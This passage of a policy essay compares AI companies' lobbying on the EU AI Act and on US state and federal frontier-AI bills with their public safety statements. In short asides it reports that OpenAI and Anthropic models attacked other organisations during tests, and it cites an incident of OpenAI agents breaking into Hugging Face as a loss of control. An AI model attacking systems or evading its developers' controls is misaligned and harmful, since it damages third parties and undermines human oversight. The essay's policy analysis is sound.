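OpenAI also wanted Parliament to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text could pass for a human's, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked that safety updates not require a new conformity assessment, and that using AI to draft job descriptions or exam questions for human review not count as high-risk. None of the four requests was about catastrophic risk.

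On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that government intervention would be "critical", according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. TIME reported that eight days later in London, he said OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU's draft AI Act, mainly of the high-risk label, and might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023).

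These positions do not flatly contradict each other, since a company can think that GPT-3 is harmless and that much more capable models will need a licence. By late May 2023 Altman was also criticising the label openly. Still, when OpenAI wrote to the people drafting a binding law, it proposed nothing like a licence, even for future models. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the white paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair to OpenAI's drafting suggestions, but he was right that the company advertised its safety practices and then resisted a law that would have set minimum standards for them.

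### The requests and the adopted law

Perrigo found that several of OpenAI's requests matched what he called the final text, which was the version Parliament approved in June 2023, before the last round of negotiations with the Council. The table instead compares the requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | General-purpose models have separate duties, with more for the most capable; a system built on one is high-risk only if its use is |
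| No high-risk label for text that could pass as human | No such label; labelling and marking duties apply instead |
| No new assessment after a safety update | No general exemption, though changes planned in the original assessment are exempt |
| Job descriptions and exam questions should not be high-risk | A system for a listed use can escape the label if, for instance, it does not materially influence decisions |

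OpenAI got most of what it wanted on every point but the third. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's requests caused that outcome.

Many others asked for the same thing. Microsoft and Google had argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. A group of trade associations opposed the French text in September 2022, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, and the US government objected a month later. Then ChatGPT became hugely popular and took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). This gave them a reason to rethink the treatment of these models that was unrelated to the white paper.

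A match between what a company requests and what legislators do is weak evidence of influence when the result was likely anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that legislators would have dropped the default label in 70 of 100 such cases without hearing from OpenAI, and in 90 after hearing from it. OpenAI's lobbying would then have made the difference in only 20 of the 90 cases in which it got what it wanted. Matching language is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI had asked the EU to focus on uses with a "material impact" on people's opportunities, and Leufer said that an exemption added afterwards "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

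The adopted law is in one way more demanding on catastrophic risk than the draft OpenAI complained about. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the late addition of a separate category for powerful models, though in Parliament's version that category carried fewer duties than the high-risk label.

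At least for OpenAI in 2022, this record is evidence against David Sacks's theory that AI companies warn of danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Kayser-Bril's theory fits better because OpenAI was asking for lighter duties, but the company did not use talk of extinction to get them.

### Whether the draft was badly aimed

The companies argue that the high-risk label made sense for a product with one purpose but made little sense for a model with thousands. The US government made this case in a paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), arguing that a supplier of general-purpose AI may know too little about how customers will use it to manage the risks of each use. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued for including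 general-purpose systems in the Act. It cited a warning by ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that leaving them out could itself stifle innovation.

Each side is partly right. OpenAI could not have listed every employer who might use GPT-3 to rank applicants. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on GPT-3 can't retrain the model or inspect its training data, so it can't manage the risks that come from the model. The sensible solution is to give the developer duties about the model and the customer duties about its use, which is roughly what the EU did. The defence therefore justifies OpenAI's objection to the label, but not an exemption from duties about the model.

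### Mistral and the French government

By November 2023 the dispute was about whether developers of powerful models should have any binding duties. Spain, which held the Council presidency, had proposed basic documentation duties for all such models and stricter ones for models used at scale, according to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. France, Germany and Italy instead wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that under their plan, developers would have published data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies.

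France had helped bring general-purpose AI into the Act only a year and a half earlier. Mistral, a Paris model developer, had been founded since then. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, led the company's lobbying, and that the German government was enthusiastic about the local developer Aleph Alpha. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2023) said that the three governments had acted under pressure from the two companies. That is plausible, but the governments may not have needed much pressure if they wanted national AI champions.

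The negotiators agreed in December 2023 to keep binding duties, so Mistral lost the main argument despite its close ties to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The agreement exempted developers that release their models openly, as Mistral then did, from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models were among the most capable.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, found that companies and trade associations held two-thirds of the meetings about AI with members of Parliament in 2023, according to Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document of suggested changes.

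### The 2025 code of practice

The Act sets out the duties of model developers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies and other groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

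Some 26 companies signed the code at the start, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", which suggests that xAI objected less to the rules on catastrophic risk than to the others.

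Signing the code of practice is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its legal costs might also have signed. The Act binds every developer whether it signs or not, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The drafters softened the code in at least one respect. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The final code requires them to assess four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them. The dangers that AI executives talk about most stayed in the code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final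 version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calling the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Her remark confirms that companies had a say in the code, but it doesn't show that they caused this change.

### The 2026 delay and the Commission's new powers

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act before its high-risk rules took effect. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, effective 2 December 2026.

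Companies that make or use hiring software, medical devices and industrial machinery have the most to gain from the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. They got much of what they wanted on the high-risk rules but no pause in the general-purpose duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may benefit where they sell high-risk systems themselves, but the Omnibus is poor evidence that frontier developers escaped rules on catastrophic risk.

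Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, access their models for evaluation, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that, according to a Commission spokesman, it could even recall a model in extreme cases. On paper, these powers go well beyond light regulation, but the AI Office, which exercises them, had only 38 people in its safety team, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

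The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to respond, after both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. It is unclear whether the Act covers those attacks, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that a Commission official argued the Act could apply if a model escaped its test and affected the EU market, and that the Commission had so far found no breach.

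According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has said that the industry's warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A regulator who takes that view doesn't have to decide whether the company is sincere.

### OpenAI and Meta on the four questions

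OpenAI's lobbying only partly matched its public statements. Altman asked for strict regulation in general while his company tried to narrow the strictest law under consideration, though it had a reasonable objection to how that law classified its models. His licensing proposal placed very little burden on OpenAI, because Congress was nowhere near adopting it, and Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from it. The safety practices OpenAI described in 2022 were its own policies, which it could change at will, but the Commission can now enforce duties against it. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's private position until TIME obtained the white paper, and they still depend on the Commission to find out whether OpenAI is meeting those duties.

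Meta's lobbying was more consistent with its public statements, since it criticised the EU's rules openly as well as in private. Because it refused the code, it now has to prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny. But refusing also spared it the code's commitments, so the refusal doesn't tell us much about whether Kaplan's legal objections were sincere. The Act still binds Meta, and the Commission can inspect its models just as it can inspect OpenAI's. But Meta made no enforceable promises under the code, and without the code's common format, its safety work will be harder to compare with its competitors'.

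## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have proposed similar duties for AI companies several times since 2024. This lets us compare a company's positions across bills. If a company opposed a duty in 2024 and backed a similar one in 2026, either the company changed its mind or the duty changed, so the details of the bills matter.

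### What SB 1047 required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first and strictest of these bills. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

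Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

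The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone was hurt. Developers did not need a licence, but these powers went well beyond light regulation.

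### The letters about SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a national security matter and federal agencies have the expertise. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

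Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials overseeing weapons risks but not to safety plans, audits or incident reports as such. OpenAI had already shown a preference for federal rules the year before, when Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency.

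But there was no federal law to take SB 1047's place. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one funded AI education, so none would have required much of OpenAI. SB 1047 also had a clause yielding to any federal law that preempted it, so California could have acted first without obstructing Congress.

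Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to an AI safety bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It wanted developers to be free to decide what their safety plans contained, but to publish them and be honest about whether they followed them. If a substandard plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic called this last point the core of its proposal. It reasoned that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

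Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the new state agency and the duty on cloud companies to check their customers, narrow the protection for whistleblowers, and allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. It said a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

Legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. They dropped the planned agency but created a smaller board. They required developers to take "reasonable care", where an earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. As Anthropic had asked, they also made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. But they kept the 72-hour deadline and the customer checks. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

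On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He was still worried about injunctions and the state's influence over auditors (Anthropic, 2024). The letter did not endorse the bill, but it was a favourable assessment of binding regulation that much of the industry wanted Newsom to veto.

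ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, has been harsher about Anthropic. Its *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistent statements by AI companies, sets Amodei's warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years beside his company's lobbying in California. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying to allow fines only after a catastrophe. This slightly exaggerates Anthropic's position, because the company's July letter accepted earlier enforcement against companies that published no plan, ignored or misrepresented their plan, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The list also leaves out the August letter and, oddly, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which is a better example of the behaviour it condemns.

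Meta had objected to the bill in June 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. Government Technology reported that Meta also complained that developers could be held responsible for what other people did with their models. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, answered that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good reason should take responsibility for the consequences.

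Meta had a real problem because it gave its models away and could not recall them. The final bill partly solved this by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But the inability to recall an open model is also a reason to be more careful before releasing one.

Google sent its own letter that month, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter on Californian politics. Google and Meta also belong to NetChoice, a trade association that asked Newsom for a veto and called the bill's catastrophic harms "theoretical" (NetChoice, 2024). Google did not write NetChoice's letter, but it helps fund the association. NetChoice was dismissing a danger that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had treated as grave a year earlier, when he signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

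A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". This was misleading, because under the version sent to him, a developer that took reasonable care would have met the bill's standard even if its model later caused harm.

### Whether to enforce before harm occurs

Anthropic disagreed with the bill's supporters mainly about whether the state should act against a company before its model had hurt anyone.

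Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong tests, and companies would then spend their time on those. If companies instead had to pay for catastrophes, they would have a reason to find out how to prevent them. This is a good argument against detailed instructions, but a weaker one against a general duty of reasonable care, which lets a company choose its own precautions as long as they are sensible.

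Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk, although the public would gain far more than that. Amodei's August letter mentioned insurance rules as one way to strengthen incentives. Compulsory insurance could bring the developer's expected loss closer to the expected damage, if insurers were willing to offer enough cover.

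Anthropic thought deterrence would also appeal to people who doubted the risk, since they could skip precautions "at their own peril". But most of the harm would fall on other people, which is the usual reason for having safety rules.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

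These reasons don't fit well with Newsom's decision exactly a year later to sign Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Advice from a group of academics in the meantime may have changed his mind. But the two bills differ much more in what they require of companies than in which models they cover, so the burden of SB 1047 and the industry's opposition to it probably mattered more than its threshold.

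### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The California Legislature kept several parts of SB 1047 in SB 53, including incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and civil penalties that the Attorney General enforces. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and follow it. SB 53 does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, and it does not require annual audits. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic asked for in 2024.

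Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. The bill was close to what Anthropic had proposed the year before, but it lacked the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Amodei had warned in an August 2024 letter that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and supporting the best bill available was reasonable, but Anthropic accepted less than it had said was needed.

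OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By April 2026 a spokesperson was citing OpenAI's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). That description is generous to OpenAI, given its earlier request to Newsom.

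New York legislators passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The NYU centre does not blame any particular company for the loss of the audit requirement, so it would be unfair to assume that either was responsible. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026).

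### The Illinois bill to limit liability

In spring 2026 OpenAI backed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), an Illinois bill that would have limited AI developers' liability for critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model acting on its own. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had published a safety plan and a report on the model, followed the plan, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

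Suppose a developer carelessly omits from its plan a test that all its competitors run, and a customer then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The developer would probably not be liable under SB 3444, because recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and this developer was only careless. It would probably share liability under Anthropic's 2024 proposal, because its plan fell short of best practice.

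Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on AI liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that the law on highly dangerous activities does not typically consider the company's state of mind. OpenAI defended the bill by saying that it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. A legislature might sensibly limit liability in return for strict safety rules or compulsory insurance, but SB 3444 required little beyond a plan that the company wrote itself.

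Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. According to Munis, SB 3261 did not add liability for catastrophes, so in 2026 Anthropic was defending existing law and no longer asking for the stronger liability it had proposed in 2024.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that the company's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which requires developers to publish safety plans only as a condition of the shield and does almost nothing else. Although Lehane may be right that nobody senior at OpenAI had read the bill carefully, a spokesperson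 had defended its approach to WIRED, and it contained the same alternatives that OpenAI had requested from Newsom in 2025, under which a company could qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules or making an agreement with a federal agency.

### The Illinois audit law

OpenAI then endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315. Anthropic also endorsed it and says it was the first AI developer to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

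The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a safety plan, comply with it, and hire an auditor to check that it has. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, a common weakness of private audits.

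This audit is easier to pass than the one in SB 1047. The NYU centre points out that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is adequate or the model is safe. SB 1047's auditor would also have had to consider whether the developer was taking reasonable care, which was one of Anthropic's worries in 2024.

The duty to report incidents is narrower too, although the 72-hour deadline is the same. In SB 1047, an incident included a model doing something that no user had asked for and that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. In Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The best-known example of losing control of AI, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of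 catastrophe.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat.

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, arguing that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre answers that the 2028 start leaves time to develop both, and that a legal requirement will create demand for auditors. Google and Meta are members of NetChoice, but this does not show that either company opposed the bill.

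California legislators have considered two other bills on outside checks on AI. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Support for SB 813 would be hard to interpret, because a company could want the outside checks, the protection from lawsuits, or both.

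The table compares the companies' positions on each duty. OpenAI opposed all of SB 1047 because it was a state law, so its 2024 position is the same for every duty.

| | Published plan | Incident report | Outside audit | Penalty before harm | Liability for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | For, if companies choose the contents | For, within 15 days | Worried about state influence | Only for a missing, ignored or false plan, or imminent catastrophe | For, if a poor plan contributed |
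| Anthropic, 2025 | For | For, within 15 days | Not in SB 53 | For, up to $1 million | Not in SB 53 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | For | For, within 72 hours | For, against the company's own plan | For, up to $3 million | Opposed the SB 3444 shield |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Against a state rule | Against a state rule | Against a state rule | Against a state rule | Against a state rule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Wanted EU or federal commitments to count instead | Same | Not in SB 53 | Same | Not in SB 53 |
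| OpenAI, 2026 | For | For, within 72 hours | For, against the company's own plan | For, up to $3 million | Backed SB 3444, then disowned its shield |
| Meta, 2024 | Objected that testing standards did not exist | – | – | – | Against liability for other people's use |

### Why the positions changed

The companies may have been persuaded. AI became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, so someone who thought strict rules premature in 2024 could sincerely want them now. This fits Anthropic fairly well. Amodei wrote in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026 he asked for a government power to block dangerous releases, which would be at least as strong as the injunctions he had worried about. A company is easier to believe if it said in advance when it might accept stricter rules than if it finds a new objection each year.

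The same explanation works less well for OpenAI. In 2024 it argued that states were the wrong regulators, not that the danger was too distant for regulation, and more capable models don't make states better regulators. It may have grown tired of waiting for Congress, since it told Munis that it would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation. But it backed SB 3444 and SB 315 in the same spring, and a company newly convinced that AI developers needed more accountability would not have wanted SB 3444.

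The other possibility is that the companies accepted rules once they were mild or inevitable. Mildness explains much of their support. The laws OpenAI supported in 2026 have smaller fines, narrower incident reports and an easier audit than the bill it opposed in 2024, and they don't forbid it to release a dangerous model. They also overlap so much that a company complying with two of them can comply with the third at little extra cost. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three as essentially a national framework. If Congress copies them into a federal law that preempts stricter state rules, the companies may benefit from having supported them.

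The explanation that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 because it was bound to pass is less convincing. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, but the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic may have made it easier for legislators to vote for it. New York had dropped its audit requirement only months earlier, and three trade groups evidently thought it worth trying to get the same result in Illinois. OpenAI could have stayed silent and let them oppose the audit on its behalf. Its endorsement is therefore some evidence in its favour, but not much, because the audit costs little.

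A better test would be a bill that holds a careless developer liable for a catastrophe, or one with penalties as large as SB 1047's. Anthropic has proposed such liability in writing, but the bills it has endorsed since do not include it. OpenAI has asked for neither the liability nor the larger penalties, and it briefly backed a bill that would have ruled out that liability.

Still, SB 315 will turn some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. From 2028 a large developer that ignores its own safety plan will break the law in Illinois, and an outside party will check whether it has followed the plan. How much this achieves depends on what the developer puts in the plan. The NYU centre notes that some existing plans contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no company could breach. A developer can also weaken its plan at any time, provided it publishes the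 new version and its reasons within 30 days.

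## OpenAI and the fight over a federal law, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Congress and the White House have since tried several times to replace state AI laws with a national policy, so OpenAI has had to say what kind of federal law it would accept. None of these attempts had produced a federal statute by the end of November 2026.

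### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with nothing to replace them. It was part of a budget bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That March, OpenAI had asked the White House for similar relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. In August, OpenAI (2025) sent Newsom its similar request about California's rules.

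President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

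Neither document is a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. But states can weaken or abandon AI rules without losing in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House told a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

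In July, OpenAI's policy chief set out the company's approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which did not mention the order or the March framework. He complained of a "patchwork" of state laws, as opponents of state regulation usually do. But he also encouraged states to keep passing laws that mirrored one another until Congress acted, which is hard to reconcile with an order meant to discourage such laws. He called this "reverse federalism", because the states would create a common standard that Congress could later adopt.

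### The bills in Congress

OpenAI explained what it wanted from Congress in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, a policy agenda published on 3 June 2026. *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the agenda's proposed requirements, which include safety plans, independent audits, incident reports, protection of models against theft, and liability without "blanket safe harbors". In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI's position on liability had clearly changed since that spring, when it backed SB 3444, the Illinois bill with a liability shield.

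A day later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The draft required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft defined such a risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

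The draft set penalties of up to $1 million per day, whereas the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million in total. In return, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, though not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called this a "generational mistake" that turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down other state laws.

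Lehane called the proposal "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. His approval is consistent with OpenAI's blueprint, but the draft would both impose federal duties and displace state laws, so we can't tell from his approval which OpenAI cared about more.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bill preserves generally applicable law, state rules for businesses and people who use AI, and protections for children. Section 9(b) does not obviously cover liability for a catastrophe or a ban on releasing dangerous models, so states might still be able to pass some of the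 strongest parts of SB 1047.

In September OpenAI backed the bill's mandatory audits but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, so stricter state laws would still apply. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses of Congress, which makes a floor more likely to pass than it was in July.

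The rewrite would keep many of the federal duties OpenAI asked for and remove most of what it wanted in exchange. OpenAI's support for it anyway would be good evidence that the duties matter to the company. If OpenAI instead decides a federal law is no longer worth having, preemption was probably its main reason for wanting one.

### The argument for one national standard

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gives an example of why differing state laws can be a problem. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said that such inconsistencies hurt smaller businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would save the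 federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association simply assumes.

Butler answered that Congress should adopt the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. He has the stronger argument on frontier safety, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois already overlap heavily, and Lehane himself praised the three states for agreeing on the main elements.

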